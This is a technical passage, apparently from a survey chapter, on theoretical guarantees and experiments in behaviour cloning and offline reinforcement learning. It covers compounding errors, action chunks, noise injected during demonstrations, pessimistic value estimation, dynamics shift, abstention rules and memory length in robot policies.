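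A learner that matches the recordings has to output $-0.6y$ and choose some response $kx$ to deviations in x. Each step then multiplies x by $1.4+k$ on machine 1 and by $-0.9+k$ on machine 2. These factors are 2.3 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, $k=-0.25$, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, and a deviation on either machine grows more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

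Copying an expert can destabilise a machine that is stable when left alone. On machine 1, the term $0.6y$ stabilises x, because a positive x makes y negative, which pulls x back. The expert cancels this term and corrects x directly. The recordings show the cancellation but not the correction that replaces it. A learner that did nothing would keep both machines stable, but would fail to do what the expert visibly does.

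A learner could copy linear rules like these exactly after a few recordings, so the proof needs another source for the first deviation. In half of the rollouts, the machine starts in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows an unknown curved function and takes the machine exactly to the origin. The learner can estimate that function only to within about $\epsilon_n$, so it arrives with a small error in x. Any smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin, so the argument about the two factors applies there.

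Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a simulated version of the construction. During behaviour cloning, the error on held-out recordings fell while the cost of rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because their effects die out in a stable system.

### Policies that avoid the trap

The lower bound fails for policies that aren't simple. Suppose a deviation follows $z_{t+1}=\pm1.2z_t+a_t$ and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between $a=-1.2z$ and $a=+1.2z$ removes the deviation within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's first response. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random also succeeds eventually, although each wrong choice multiplies the deviation by 2.4.

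Making a policy random helps less than giving it memory. For a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost either grows exponentially or, as data accumulate, shrinks more slowly than the training error. They measure cost in a way that gives more weight to rare, large failures.

If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, none of these techniques helps in the worst case. On some problems, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings does worse than the expert by at least a constant times $\min\{2^T\epsilon_n,1\}$, even if its policy is randomized, changes abruptly between nearby states or uses the full history. Halving the training error $\epsilon_n$ therefore offsets the effect of only one additional step in the horizon $T$. The construction needs more state coordinates as the horizon grows, for example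 43 for a horizon of 100 steps, because in a space with few dimensions a policy can try every possible correction. Legged robots and robot hands can have that many coordinates, but the theorem doesn't show that their dynamics resemble the construction.

### Demonstrations that are spread out

In all these constructions the expert's data leave out some direction in which the policy will later stray. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the data leave out no direction. They require that, at every step after the first, the expert's states have a probability density that varies smoothly over a convex region, with only a small probability $\delta$ of a state near the edge or outside. The expert must stabilise the system, which may be unstable alone, and both policies must be smooth. Once the training error is below a certain threshold, the extra cost is at most

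$$c'\,T\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\big(\Delta+\sqrt{\delta}\big)$$

where $c'$ depends on the number of coordinates and the smoothness of the policies. The growth in T is linear.

If two smooth policies agree closely throughout a region of states, they must also respond in nearly the same way to small changes within it. A learned policy that matches the expert throughout the region therefore copies the expert's corrections as well as the actions. But skilled experts rarely provide data that covers such a region, because they seldom stray from their usual trajectories.

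Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two further changes limit compounding errors, one to the policy and one to the data. Both theorems compare squared errors. Let $E_{\text{train}}$ be the expected sum of the policy's squared action errors on the demonstrations. Let $E_{\text{roll}}$ be the expected sum of the squared distances between the policy's rollout and the expert's, in states and actions, with each step capped at 1.

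### Action chunks in stable systems

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once and then executes without looking again. For a system that is stable alone, Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks give

$$E_{\text{roll}}\le c\,E_{\text{train}}$$

with a constant c that doesn't depend on the horizon. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react to a deviation, and the system's own stability shrinks it. When the policy looks again, its reaction may enlarge what is left, but only by a limited factor. If the chunk is long enough for the shrinking to outweigh the reaction, deviations decline from one chunk to the next.

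Suppose the policy's reaction can enlarge a deviation up to 20 times. If the system shrinks deviations by 10% per step, a chunk needs at least 29 actions to offset this, since $20\times0.9^{29}$ is just under 1. If the system halves them at each step, five actions are enough. In the theorem, the required length is the logarithm of a polynomial in $L$ and $C$, divided by $\log(1/\rho)$. This requirement applies to the execution horizon, so a policy that predicts 30 actions but executes only the first before observing again does not get the theorem's guarantee.

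The theorem also places a condition on how the policy produces its chunks. It treats each chunk as the result of a simulation in which a policy that reacts at every step acts on some model of the dynamics, and it requires that policy to be stable on that model. The model needn't resemble the real system, although $E_{\text{train}}$ will be low only if the resulting actions match the expert's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition.

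Many robot arms seem to meet the requirement of a stable system, because the policy only commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From many states, he replayed a recorded action sequence with a small error in the first action and fitted a growth rate to the deviation over 24 steps. At most 5.5% of the states in any dataset had a rate that clearly amounted to halving the deviation or better, while between 3% and 31% had one that clearly amounted to at least doubling it. For the rest, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify.

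Deviations typically grew during the first few steps and then levelled off. The constant $C$ allows for the early growth, but the definition also requires a later decline. Some of the unclassified states may be stable, with deviations that shrink slowly, which would technically satisfy the theorem. But if a deviation takes more than 24 steps to halve, a policy that can enlarge it 20-fold would need chunks of over 100 actions, and in six of the tasks Goyal's policies produced only eight at a time. Deviations also seldom shrank when the learned policies reacted at every step, so these policies did not reproduce the stability that a human expert provides.

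These measurements make it doubtful that the theorem explains most of the benefit of chunks in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proposes instead that the benefit comes from acting on older observations, though its proof also assumes that two states never move further apart under the same action.

### Noise added while the expert acts

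Executing actions in chunks in an unstable system leaves errors to grow uncorrected for longer. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. While the expert acts, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine executes it, but the dataset stores the action the expert intended. Half of the demonstrations use this procedure and the other half are ordinary.

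The theorem requires the expert to stabilise the system, and it requires the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy all to be smooth. If the noise level $\sigma$ is below a limit set by that smoothness, then

$$E_{\text{roll}}\le \frac{c\,T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{train}}$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the mixed dataset. The growth is linear in the horizon, and the expert doesn't have to label any situations that the learned policy has reached.

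In the two-coordinate illustration, suppose the noise pushes z to 0.05. The expert responds with −0.045, and the network can learn the correction $v=-0.9z$ from many such pairs. This correction reduces the per-step growth factor to 0.3. If the network's action is still wrong by up to e at every step, the deviation stays below $e(1+0.3+0.3^2+\cdots)=e/0.7$, or about 1.43e, which is 0.0014 for e = 0.001. The correction doesn't have to be exact, because any slope between −2.2 and −0.2 keeps the factor between −1 and 1.

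The noise can leave some states unreached, whereas the theorem for spread-out data requires coverage of every possible state. The noise and the policy's mistakes both enter the system through the policy's actions, so they push the state in the same directions. The noise therefore produces the most data where the system is most sensitive, and mistakes hardly grow in directions that the noise hardly disturbs.

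The ordinary demonstrations are necessary because noise also shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner with only noisy recordings can be left with an error of order $\sigma^4$, which more recordings are unlikely to remove when actions have many dimensions. Engineers would then have to keep the noise very weak, whereas adding ordinary demonstrations lets them use the strongest noise that the smoothness limit permits. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts the factor multiplying $E_{\text{train}}$ to a quarter.

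This theorem's smoothness assumption fails when a gripper touches an object, because the gripper's motion changes abruptly. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable in tasks that need great dexterity. Engineers also have to add the noise while recording, because clean demonstrations don't show how the expert would have responded to a disturbance. Adding noise to the stored actions afterwards can't supply that information.

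## Guarantees when the data do not cover the deployed world

To improve on the expert, offline reinforcement learning has to estimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and the usual method tends to favour those actions.

### How untried actions come to look good

Most methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each recorded step contains a situation, an action, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Training moves the estimate towards a target built from them:

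$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including untried ones, for which the network can only extrapolate.

Suppose all actions in $s'$ are equally good, and the estimates for ten untried ones have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 points too high. The update copies this excess into $Q(s,a)$, which becomes part of the target for the step before. If the estimates there centre on the inflated value and have new errors, the next update adds another 1.54 points. After 20 steps backwards, the estimate is about 31 points too high.

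An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot try an overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate, so the error remains. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that when the values are stored in a table, training converges to the best values for a different world, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

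They also trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same million steps with the same algorithm, but only one had chosen the actions in those steps. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent, trained on a million steps from an expert, soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

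### Pessimism

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits the policy to actions similar to those recorded in comparable situations. One network proposes such actions, a second adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest value as estimated by a third. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds with finitely many situations, a version of BCQ that stores values in a table does at least as well as the data-collecting policy from any situation in the data.

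Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of doubtful actions instead. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If each action has its own table entry, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

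$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

An action's estimated value falls by $4\alpha$ if the learned policy takes it 50% of the time and the data contain it 10% of the time. With the percentages reversed, it rises by $0.8\alpha$. Averaged over the learned policy's choices, the losses outweigh the gains. Kumar and colleagues prove that for large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, although the estimates for individual actions may still be too high. On many benchmark tasks, their method achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

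### The coverage that pessimism needs

Suppose 1,000 recorded journeys on route A scored 0.70 on average, and four on route B scored 0.90. A standard 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.74 for A and 0.22 to 1, the maximum score, for B. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends, 0.66 and 0.22, and chooses A.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof for this rule. Let $R(a)$ be the true mean of option $a$, $R^-(a)$ the lower end of its interval, $a^*$ the best option and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower end. If the intervals contain the true means, then $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

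$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$$

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option. A learner that picks the option with the highest average can lose much more, because a single badly measured option can make it choose wrongly.

Over many steps, the corresponding quantity is a coverage coefficient $C_\pi$, the largest ratio, over all situation-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under policy $\pi$ to its frequency in the data. If $\pi$ spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 10. If the data lack a pair that $\pi$ reaches, $C_\pi$ is infinite. Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic learner falls short of any candidate policy $\pi$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded steps, so the data need to cover only one good policy. Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require coverage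 of every candidate, which may be impossible. In a tree with two branches at each of 20 steps, for example, some policy has a coefficient of at least a million whatever the dataset.

The guarantee also requires that the network be able to represent the value of every candidate policy. For the comparison policy, applying the update to any function the network can represent must also give a function it can represent. Enlarging the network can break this second condition, called Bellman completeness.

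Even these conditions are too weak for methods that represent only the values of the best policy, as conservative Q-learning usually does. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, using a problem that starts with a choice between two roads. One gives a slightly higher reward and leads to a state where the recorded action is best. The other leads to a state where one of two untried actions is best, and the data don't show which. Both states have the same value under the best policy, so value estimates barely distinguish the roads. The learner has to detect the tiny difference in reward or infer where each road leads from single recorded steps. With enough intermediate states, this can take an arbitrarily large dataset, even though the coverage coefficient never exceeds 2. Liu and colleagues also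 identify extra conditions that make learning possible, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest.

More pessimism does not always worsen performance in new situations. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks on a robot arm mounted at four angles, 90 degrees apart, and tested them at other angles. When they lowered the values equally at all four angles, performance stayed close to the best possible, even with a reduction ten times the largest return. When the reduction differed between angles, performance fell as the reduction grew. Real datasets tend to cause uneven reductions because they cover some angles better than others. The accompanying theorems assume infinitely wide networks and a known symmetry, which few deployed systems have.

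### How much a change in dynamics can cost

All these guarantees assume that the policy acts in the world that produced the data. Suppose instead that the dynamics change, while the policy, the rewards and the starting situations stay the same. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let $d$ be the most that the change can alter the probability of any set of next situations, after any situation and action (the maximum total variation distance).

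To compare the old world with the new one, imagine a series of mixed worlds. World $k$ follows the new dynamics for the first $k$ transitions and the old dynamics after that. Worlds $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in transition $k$, after which $T-k$ rewards remain, worth between 0 and $T-k$ in total. Shifting a probability of at most $d$ between outcomes in that range changes the expected total by at most $d(T-k)$. Adding up the differences gives

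$$|V_{\text{new}}(\pi)-V_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}d\,(T-k)\;=\;\frac{d\,T(T-1)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{dT^2}{2}$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward. With $d=0.001$ and $T=100$, the policy can lose at most about 5 points out of 100.

This result, often called the simulation lemma, is nearly exact in some cases. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and never failed in the old world, but now has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. It loses an average of 4.8 points over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, it loses an average of 368 of a possible 1,000 points, while the bound is 500.

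The bound also limits the loss from keeping an old policy. If $\pi$ was the best policy in the old world, its value has fallen by at most $dT^2/2$ and any other policy's value has risen by at most the same amount, so $\pi$ is at most $dT^2$ worse than the best policy for the new world. In the example, $dT^2$ is about 10 points.

The bound is often useless for smooth physical systems. If a car moves deterministically and worn brakes carry it two centimetres further, its next position is certain to differ, so the total variation distance $d$ is 1 however close the two positions are. Counting disagreements between continuous actions has the same problem. A useful bound for such a car has to depend on distances and assume some form of stability.

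### Training against a set of worlds

If engineers can list the changes they expect, they can train for the worst of them. With $\mathcal M$ as the set of possible dynamics, robust training solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\;V_m(\pi)$$

If the deployed world is in the set, the policy achieves at least the value of this expression. When the set contains all dynamics within $d$ of the recorded ones, the inner minimum is found by moving a probability of up to $d$ from the best next situations to the worst at each step.

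A robust policy is cautious even on ordinary days. Suppose driving fast earns 1 point on a dry road and 0 on ice, while driving slowly earns 0.7 on either. A robust policy that can't distinguish the surfaces always drives slowly. If 5% of days are icy, driving fast would earn 0.95 on average, which is 0.25 points more per journey than the guaranteed 0.7. Enlarging the set of conditions the policy must handle protects against more changes but cannot raise the guaranteed value, and may lower it.

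Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that pessimism is a form of robust training in which $\mathcal M$ contains the worlds consistent with the data. Such a set may offer no protection against environment shift. For example, data recorded on dry roads excludes icy roads from $\mathcal M$, and more dry-road data excludes them more firmly.

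Ni and colleagues also use an example with two slot machines to show the drawback of caution. In the data, one machine pays out half the time and the other is never played. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays the known machine forever. An agent that maximises its average reward over all plausible worlds, and remembers what happens, tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. A full version of this method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. But it has to experiment after deployment, which may be dangerous in applications such as driving.

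### Permission to stop

*Learning When to Stop* allows the dynamics to change arbitrarily but lets the policy abstain. The learner receives $m$ recordings of an expert in the old world, with actions, and $n$ recordings of the same expert in the new world that show the situations but not the actions, such as dashcam films from another city without the steering angles. It returns a policy and a stopping rule. The policy should rarely stop in the old world, and in the new world its performance before stopping should be close to the expert's under the same rule.

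For deterministic policies, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Pick any one of them to drive.
3. Use the films from the new world to choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. Let the chosen policy drive until a validator would act differently, then stop.

The expert is among the candidates that survive step 1, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. On nearly all the films, the validators therefore have to disagree with the driving policy at least as early as any surviving candidate would. A small group of validators is enough. If someone draws $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same pool, each of the $K+1$ is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the challenger is strictly first on at most $1/(K+1)$ of the films. A game-theoretic argument extends this to a random choice of validators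 that works against every challenger, including the expert. In the old world the validators rarely disagree with the driving policy, since they all match the recordings.

With $n$ recordings of each kind and $N$ candidate policies, the stopping rate in the old world and the extra cost in the new one both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. The extra cost here is a share of the largest possible cost of a rollout, and the horizon doesn't otherwise affect how fast either quantity shrinks.

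However, the constants are large. With a million candidates, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 0.1 for validators that object too late, the theorem requires about 78,000 recordings of each kind to keep the stopping rate below 5%, and it limits the extra cost only to about a quarter of the maximum. For plain behaviour cloning in an unchanged world, 1,000 recordings were enough to bring the corresponding share below 2%.

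There is no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new world, and it may stop at the first step of every journey. The basic guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after stopping, which matters if the car stops in the middle of an icy bend. In a second version, the expert takes over when the policy stops, and performance is measured over the whole journey, so a policy is penalised for leaving the expert in a hopeless position. Both versions need films from the changed world, so they can't protect against changes that happen after the films are made.

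A small test used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The training world had no wind, and the new one had wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 recordings of each kind and three validators, a suitable threshold kept handovers near zero without wind and still triggered them often in the wind. The validators were chosen with a shortcut that kept the computation manageable. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, so the results support the general idea but not the guarantee itself.

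### A sensor that changes

A change of sensor alone can mislead a clone, as with Bo and Ghassami's driver, who judges how slippery the road is while the recorder stores only noisy proxies. A simplified version of their example shows how the clone goes wrong. Let slipperiness $U$ vary from day to day with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the sensor report $W=U+\text{noise}$. The expert brakes early whenever $U$ is above 1. The best estimate of $U$ from a reading $w$ is

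$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid W=w]=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_W^2}\,w$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the training cars it is 0.25, so the right weight is 0.8. A reading of 2 then suggests a slipperiness of 1.6, and the clone learns to brake early. In a new car with a cheaper sensor and a noise variance of 4, the right weight is 0.2. The same reading now suggests only 0.4, but the clone still brakes. More recordings from the old cars would only make its estimate of 0.8 more precise.

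Leaving out the sensor doesn't fully solve the problem, because other inputs also contain information about the road. If traffic slows on ice, a clone can learn to treat low speed as a sign of ice, and a new speed limit would then mislead it.

Bo and Ghassami instead propose that, in each observed state, the policy should take the action the expert would choose most often if someone set that state from outside and slipperiness varied as it does in general. Because this policy doesn't read the sensor, a change in the sensor can't affect it, but it also can't use a reliable sensor's information about today's road. The action it should take can still change if icy days become more common.

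Learning this target from recordings requires two separate sources of information about the hidden quantity. Bo and Ghassami use the noisy sensor and the previous observed state, and both must be informative enough to recover how the hidden quantity varies. They tested the method on real vital signs from intensive care patients, with blood lactate as the hidden quantity and simulated treatment decisions. When the measurement noise changed, the clone that used the proxy got much worse, while their method remained stable. The simulated doctors followed the rule that the theory assumes, so the test can't show whether real doctors follow it.

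### A change of goal that leaves no trace

Each of these guarantees assumes that the goal stays the same. Pessimism relies on the recorded rewards, the simulation bound uses the same rewards in both worlds, and *Learning When to Stop* assumes the same costs and the same expert. If every reward changes by at most $e$, a policy's total reward over $T$ steps changes by at most $eT$. But a new goal can change a reward from 1 to 0, in which case $e$ is at least 1 and the bound is at least $T$.

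No algorithm can avoid this loss if the change leaves the observations the same. Suppose two readers have identical histories of clicking on football news. One still wants football, and the other has just lost interest and now wants anything but football. A recommender that has seen only the histories must treat both readers alike. If it shows football with probability $p$, it satisfies the first reader with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so it satisfies at least one of them no more than half the time. Validators don't help, because the situation looks familiar.

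## Experiments on action chunks, noise and memory

In continuous control, theorems predict that executing actions in chunks makes errors compound less in a stable system, and that adding noise while the expert acts also reduces compounding. Researchers can test both predictions by changing one part of training or execution and counting successful rollouts. Both methods often help, but researchers disagree about why chunks do, and some evidence suggests that a policy with a longer memory does not need them.

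### How a diffusion policy produces a chunk

Two robot-learning methods from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made action chunks popular. A diffusion policy produces a chunk by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. During training, the computer takes a chunk $A$ of recorded actions and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^k=\alpha_k A+\sigma_k\,\epsilon$$

The index $k$ sets the noise level. The network receives the noisy chunk, the noise level and the latest camera images, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. To generate actions, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, until a plausible chunk of actions remains.

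This procedure helps when experts do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the two paths, and the robot knocks the cup over. A diffusion policy can produce either path, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

The robot then executes some or all of the chunk before it looks again. As this execution horizon grows, success usually rises and then falls, in an inverted U. It falls because a robot that acts for a second without looking can't respond when a part slips. The rise is harder to explain, because the best policies in reinforcement learning replan as often as possible, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Chunks also keep a real robot's arm moving while the network computes, but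 this can't fully explain the rise, because the inverted U also appears in simulators, which can wait for the network.

### Chunks in stable and unstable systems

Zhang and colleagues tested whether action chunks help because they limit compounding error. They first used a six-dimensional version of the stable but difficult systems from the lower-bound proofs, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Networks that predicted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions at a time all fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly. In rollouts, errors could grow exponentially when the network replanned at every step, and chunks limited this growth. Ordinary training was enough to produce this benefit, even though the theorem assumes a special kind of chunked policy.

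*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* reports a similar comparison, in which a diffusion policy drifted less than plain behaviour cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. The expert in this system always acts the same way in the same state, so the benefit can't come from representing several ways of doing the task. However, theorists designed both systems to make errors compound.

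A more realistic test used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on existing data and used it as the expert. It received the complete state and always produced the same action in a given state, which ruled out hidden information and varied strategies as explanations. They then trained clones on 100 of its successful episodes. Executing more actions per chunk raised success much more than predicting more actions did, but success fell when the arm executed 32 actions per chunk, moving for about a second and a half without feedback.

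In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, action chunks performed very badly. The policy controls the joints directly, without a low-level controller like the one that stabilises the arm in Tool Hang. This contrast fits the theory that chunks need a stable system, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Noise while the expert acts

For systems like HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues instead tested their method of adding noise while the expert acts. They compared it with DAgger, the best-known form of dataset aggregation, and DART, which also adds noise but adjusts it after each round of data collection to suit the learned policy's errors. All three methods used the same total number of demonstrations, which DAgger and DART collected over five rounds.

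With enough noise, the one-round method did about as well as DAgger and DART in HalfCheetah. It was more reliable than both in Humanoid, where a simulated human figure has to stay upright. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DAgger did worse there because the early policies' rollouts were poor, and DART because it shaped the noise too aggressively.

In HalfCheetah, the strongest noise changed each of the six joint commands by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the intended actions improved even at this level, while clones trained on the disturbed actions failed badly. The proportion of clean demonstrations mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. The experts were neural networks, so the intended action was always known, and disturbing it could not confuse or tire anyone. A person steering a robot by hand might react differently if it kept departing from their commands.

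Noise and long chunks can also interfere with each other. Suppose a computer disturbs the expert at every step and the expert corrects each disturbance. A policy that predicts a single action receives the disturbed state as input and can learn the correction. A policy that predicts 15 actions from the first state also has to predict corrections to disturbances that haven't happened yet, so these later corrections act like random errors in its training data.

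### Experts who remember

Zeng and colleagues propose a different reason why chunks help. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames.

Suppose a demonstrator pauses for nine steps to check a grip and lifts on the tenth. The image stays the same, so the recordings pair it with "wait" nine times and "lift" once. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited. If it samples actions in those proportions at each step, it has about a 4% chance of still waiting after 30 steps. If it always picks the more common action, it waits forever. A chunk of actions that starts just before the pause can contain both the wait and the lift.

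Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear, and completing four out of seven kitchen chores. For each task, they trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations and, separately, on demonstrations from an artificial expert whose actions depended only on information the policy also received. Every policy took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

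The policies trained on human demonstrations all showed the inverted U. With the artificial experts, an execution horizon of 1 was best in all four tasks, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. At long horizons, the robot often missed the socket for the table leg, or the table top slid away while the robot was turning the screw. These failures became rare when the robot made a new observation after every action.

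People and scripts differ in more than memory, so the most informative comparison was between two versions of the same script for the table task. In one version, Zeng and colleagues added pauses of hidden length, repeated alignment movements and a secret plan for each episode. Policies trained on demonstrations from this version showed the inverted U again, and they often hovered over the table leg and repeated the approach until time ran out.

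Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. The best execution horizon was 4 with 100 demonstrations from the script without memory, but fell to 1 with 200, and further data changed the curve only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections also shifted the best horizon little or not at all. Adding noise during the demonstrations raised success at some settings without clearly favouring shorter horizons, but Zeng and colleagues don't treat this as a clean test, because the noise had side effects that could bias the result either way. They ran all these checks only on the table task.

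### Acting on old images

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* tests the explanations in another way, using delayed policies. Lazzati and colleagues took networks trained to predict chunks and had them choose a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions can't explain any improvement.

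The experiments used Libero, a set of simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and Robomimic, the collection that includes Tool Hang. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, the policy picked a random delay at every step.

| Tasks | Latest image, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
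| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, delaying the images by a fixed amount was enough to match or outperform action chunks. The same was true for a version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Old images can help because they show the scene before the policy's latest errors, so they look more like the training data. They can also help because the human demonstrators' actions in Libero were easiest to predict from the image ten steps, or half a second, earlier.

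History-dependent experts explained only part of the benefit of action chunks. Across the 90 Libero tasks, how much an older image improved the prediction of human actions correlated little with how much chunks raised success. In several tasks the latest image predicted the actions about as well as an older one, yet chunks still helped a lot. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunks also reduce compounding error, which is plausible with only 50 demonstrations per task.

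On Tool Hang, random delays worked nearly as well as chunks, but fixed delays did much worse. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are better than those of a single one. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict the same action from many earlier images, and both chunks and random delays use all these predictions. Ensembles of separately trained networks did even better, raising success on Robomimic's Transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%. But averaging one network's predictions from different images reached only 42.2% on Tool Hang, although averaging is the usual way for an ensemble to reduce error. Random delays may also help by breaking up pauses and loops, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the ensemble effect.

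Random delays also matched or beat action chunks in three tasks on a real robot arm, including putting a carrot in a bowl. Each task had 50 demonstrations and 50 trials of each method.

### Why robots had short memories

A longer memory would let a policy track how long it has been waiting. Yet most robot policies take only one or two frames as input, largely because of a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that extra information can make a cloned policy worse, because the policy can rely on an input that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

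The most common misleading input is the policy's own last action, as with the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. If a driver makes 300 decisions at a red light and only the last is to move, a network that copies its previous action matches the driver 299 times but never drives off. Removing the previous action from the inputs doesn't solve the problem if the network receives several frames, because it can infer the action from the movement between them.

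As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained policies under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then found the right assumption by acting in the environment. They tested this only in simplified settings that imitated the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action and describes a simpler method that needs no trials during training.

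More recent work has found memory less fragile, given enough data and a suitable network. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) compares nearly 200 policies across five tasks. It reports that simply adding frames works reasonably well if the network uses cross-attention, which lets it weigh each stored frame separately while generating actions. When data were scarce, training one policy on a sequence of different memory lengths gave 1.25 to 2 times the performance of the best simple approach.

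Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of network for several tasks and added a second image encoder for the two newest frames. During training, they blanked out this encoder's output 30% of the time so that the network would learn to use the older frames. Without the extra encoder, the best success rates were similar, but success rates varied more with the execution horizon. Long-memory policies sometimes needed shorter training. In one real task, using the last saved version of the network instead of an earlier one lowered success by up to 40%.

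Memory still failed in one of the two simulators that Zeng and colleagues used for the T-shaped block, where success fell substantially as they added frames. They suspect that the plain, brightly lit scenes made different states look alike and so worsened causal confusion, but they didn't test this.

### Long memory with short chunks

If action chunks mainly make up for missing memory, a policy with more memory should need shorter chunks. Zeng and colleagues trained policies with 2 to 20 frames of memory on 200 human demonstrations of the table task. The best execution horizon was 6 with 2 frames, and 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames. The best horizon also shortened with more memory in the other three tasks.

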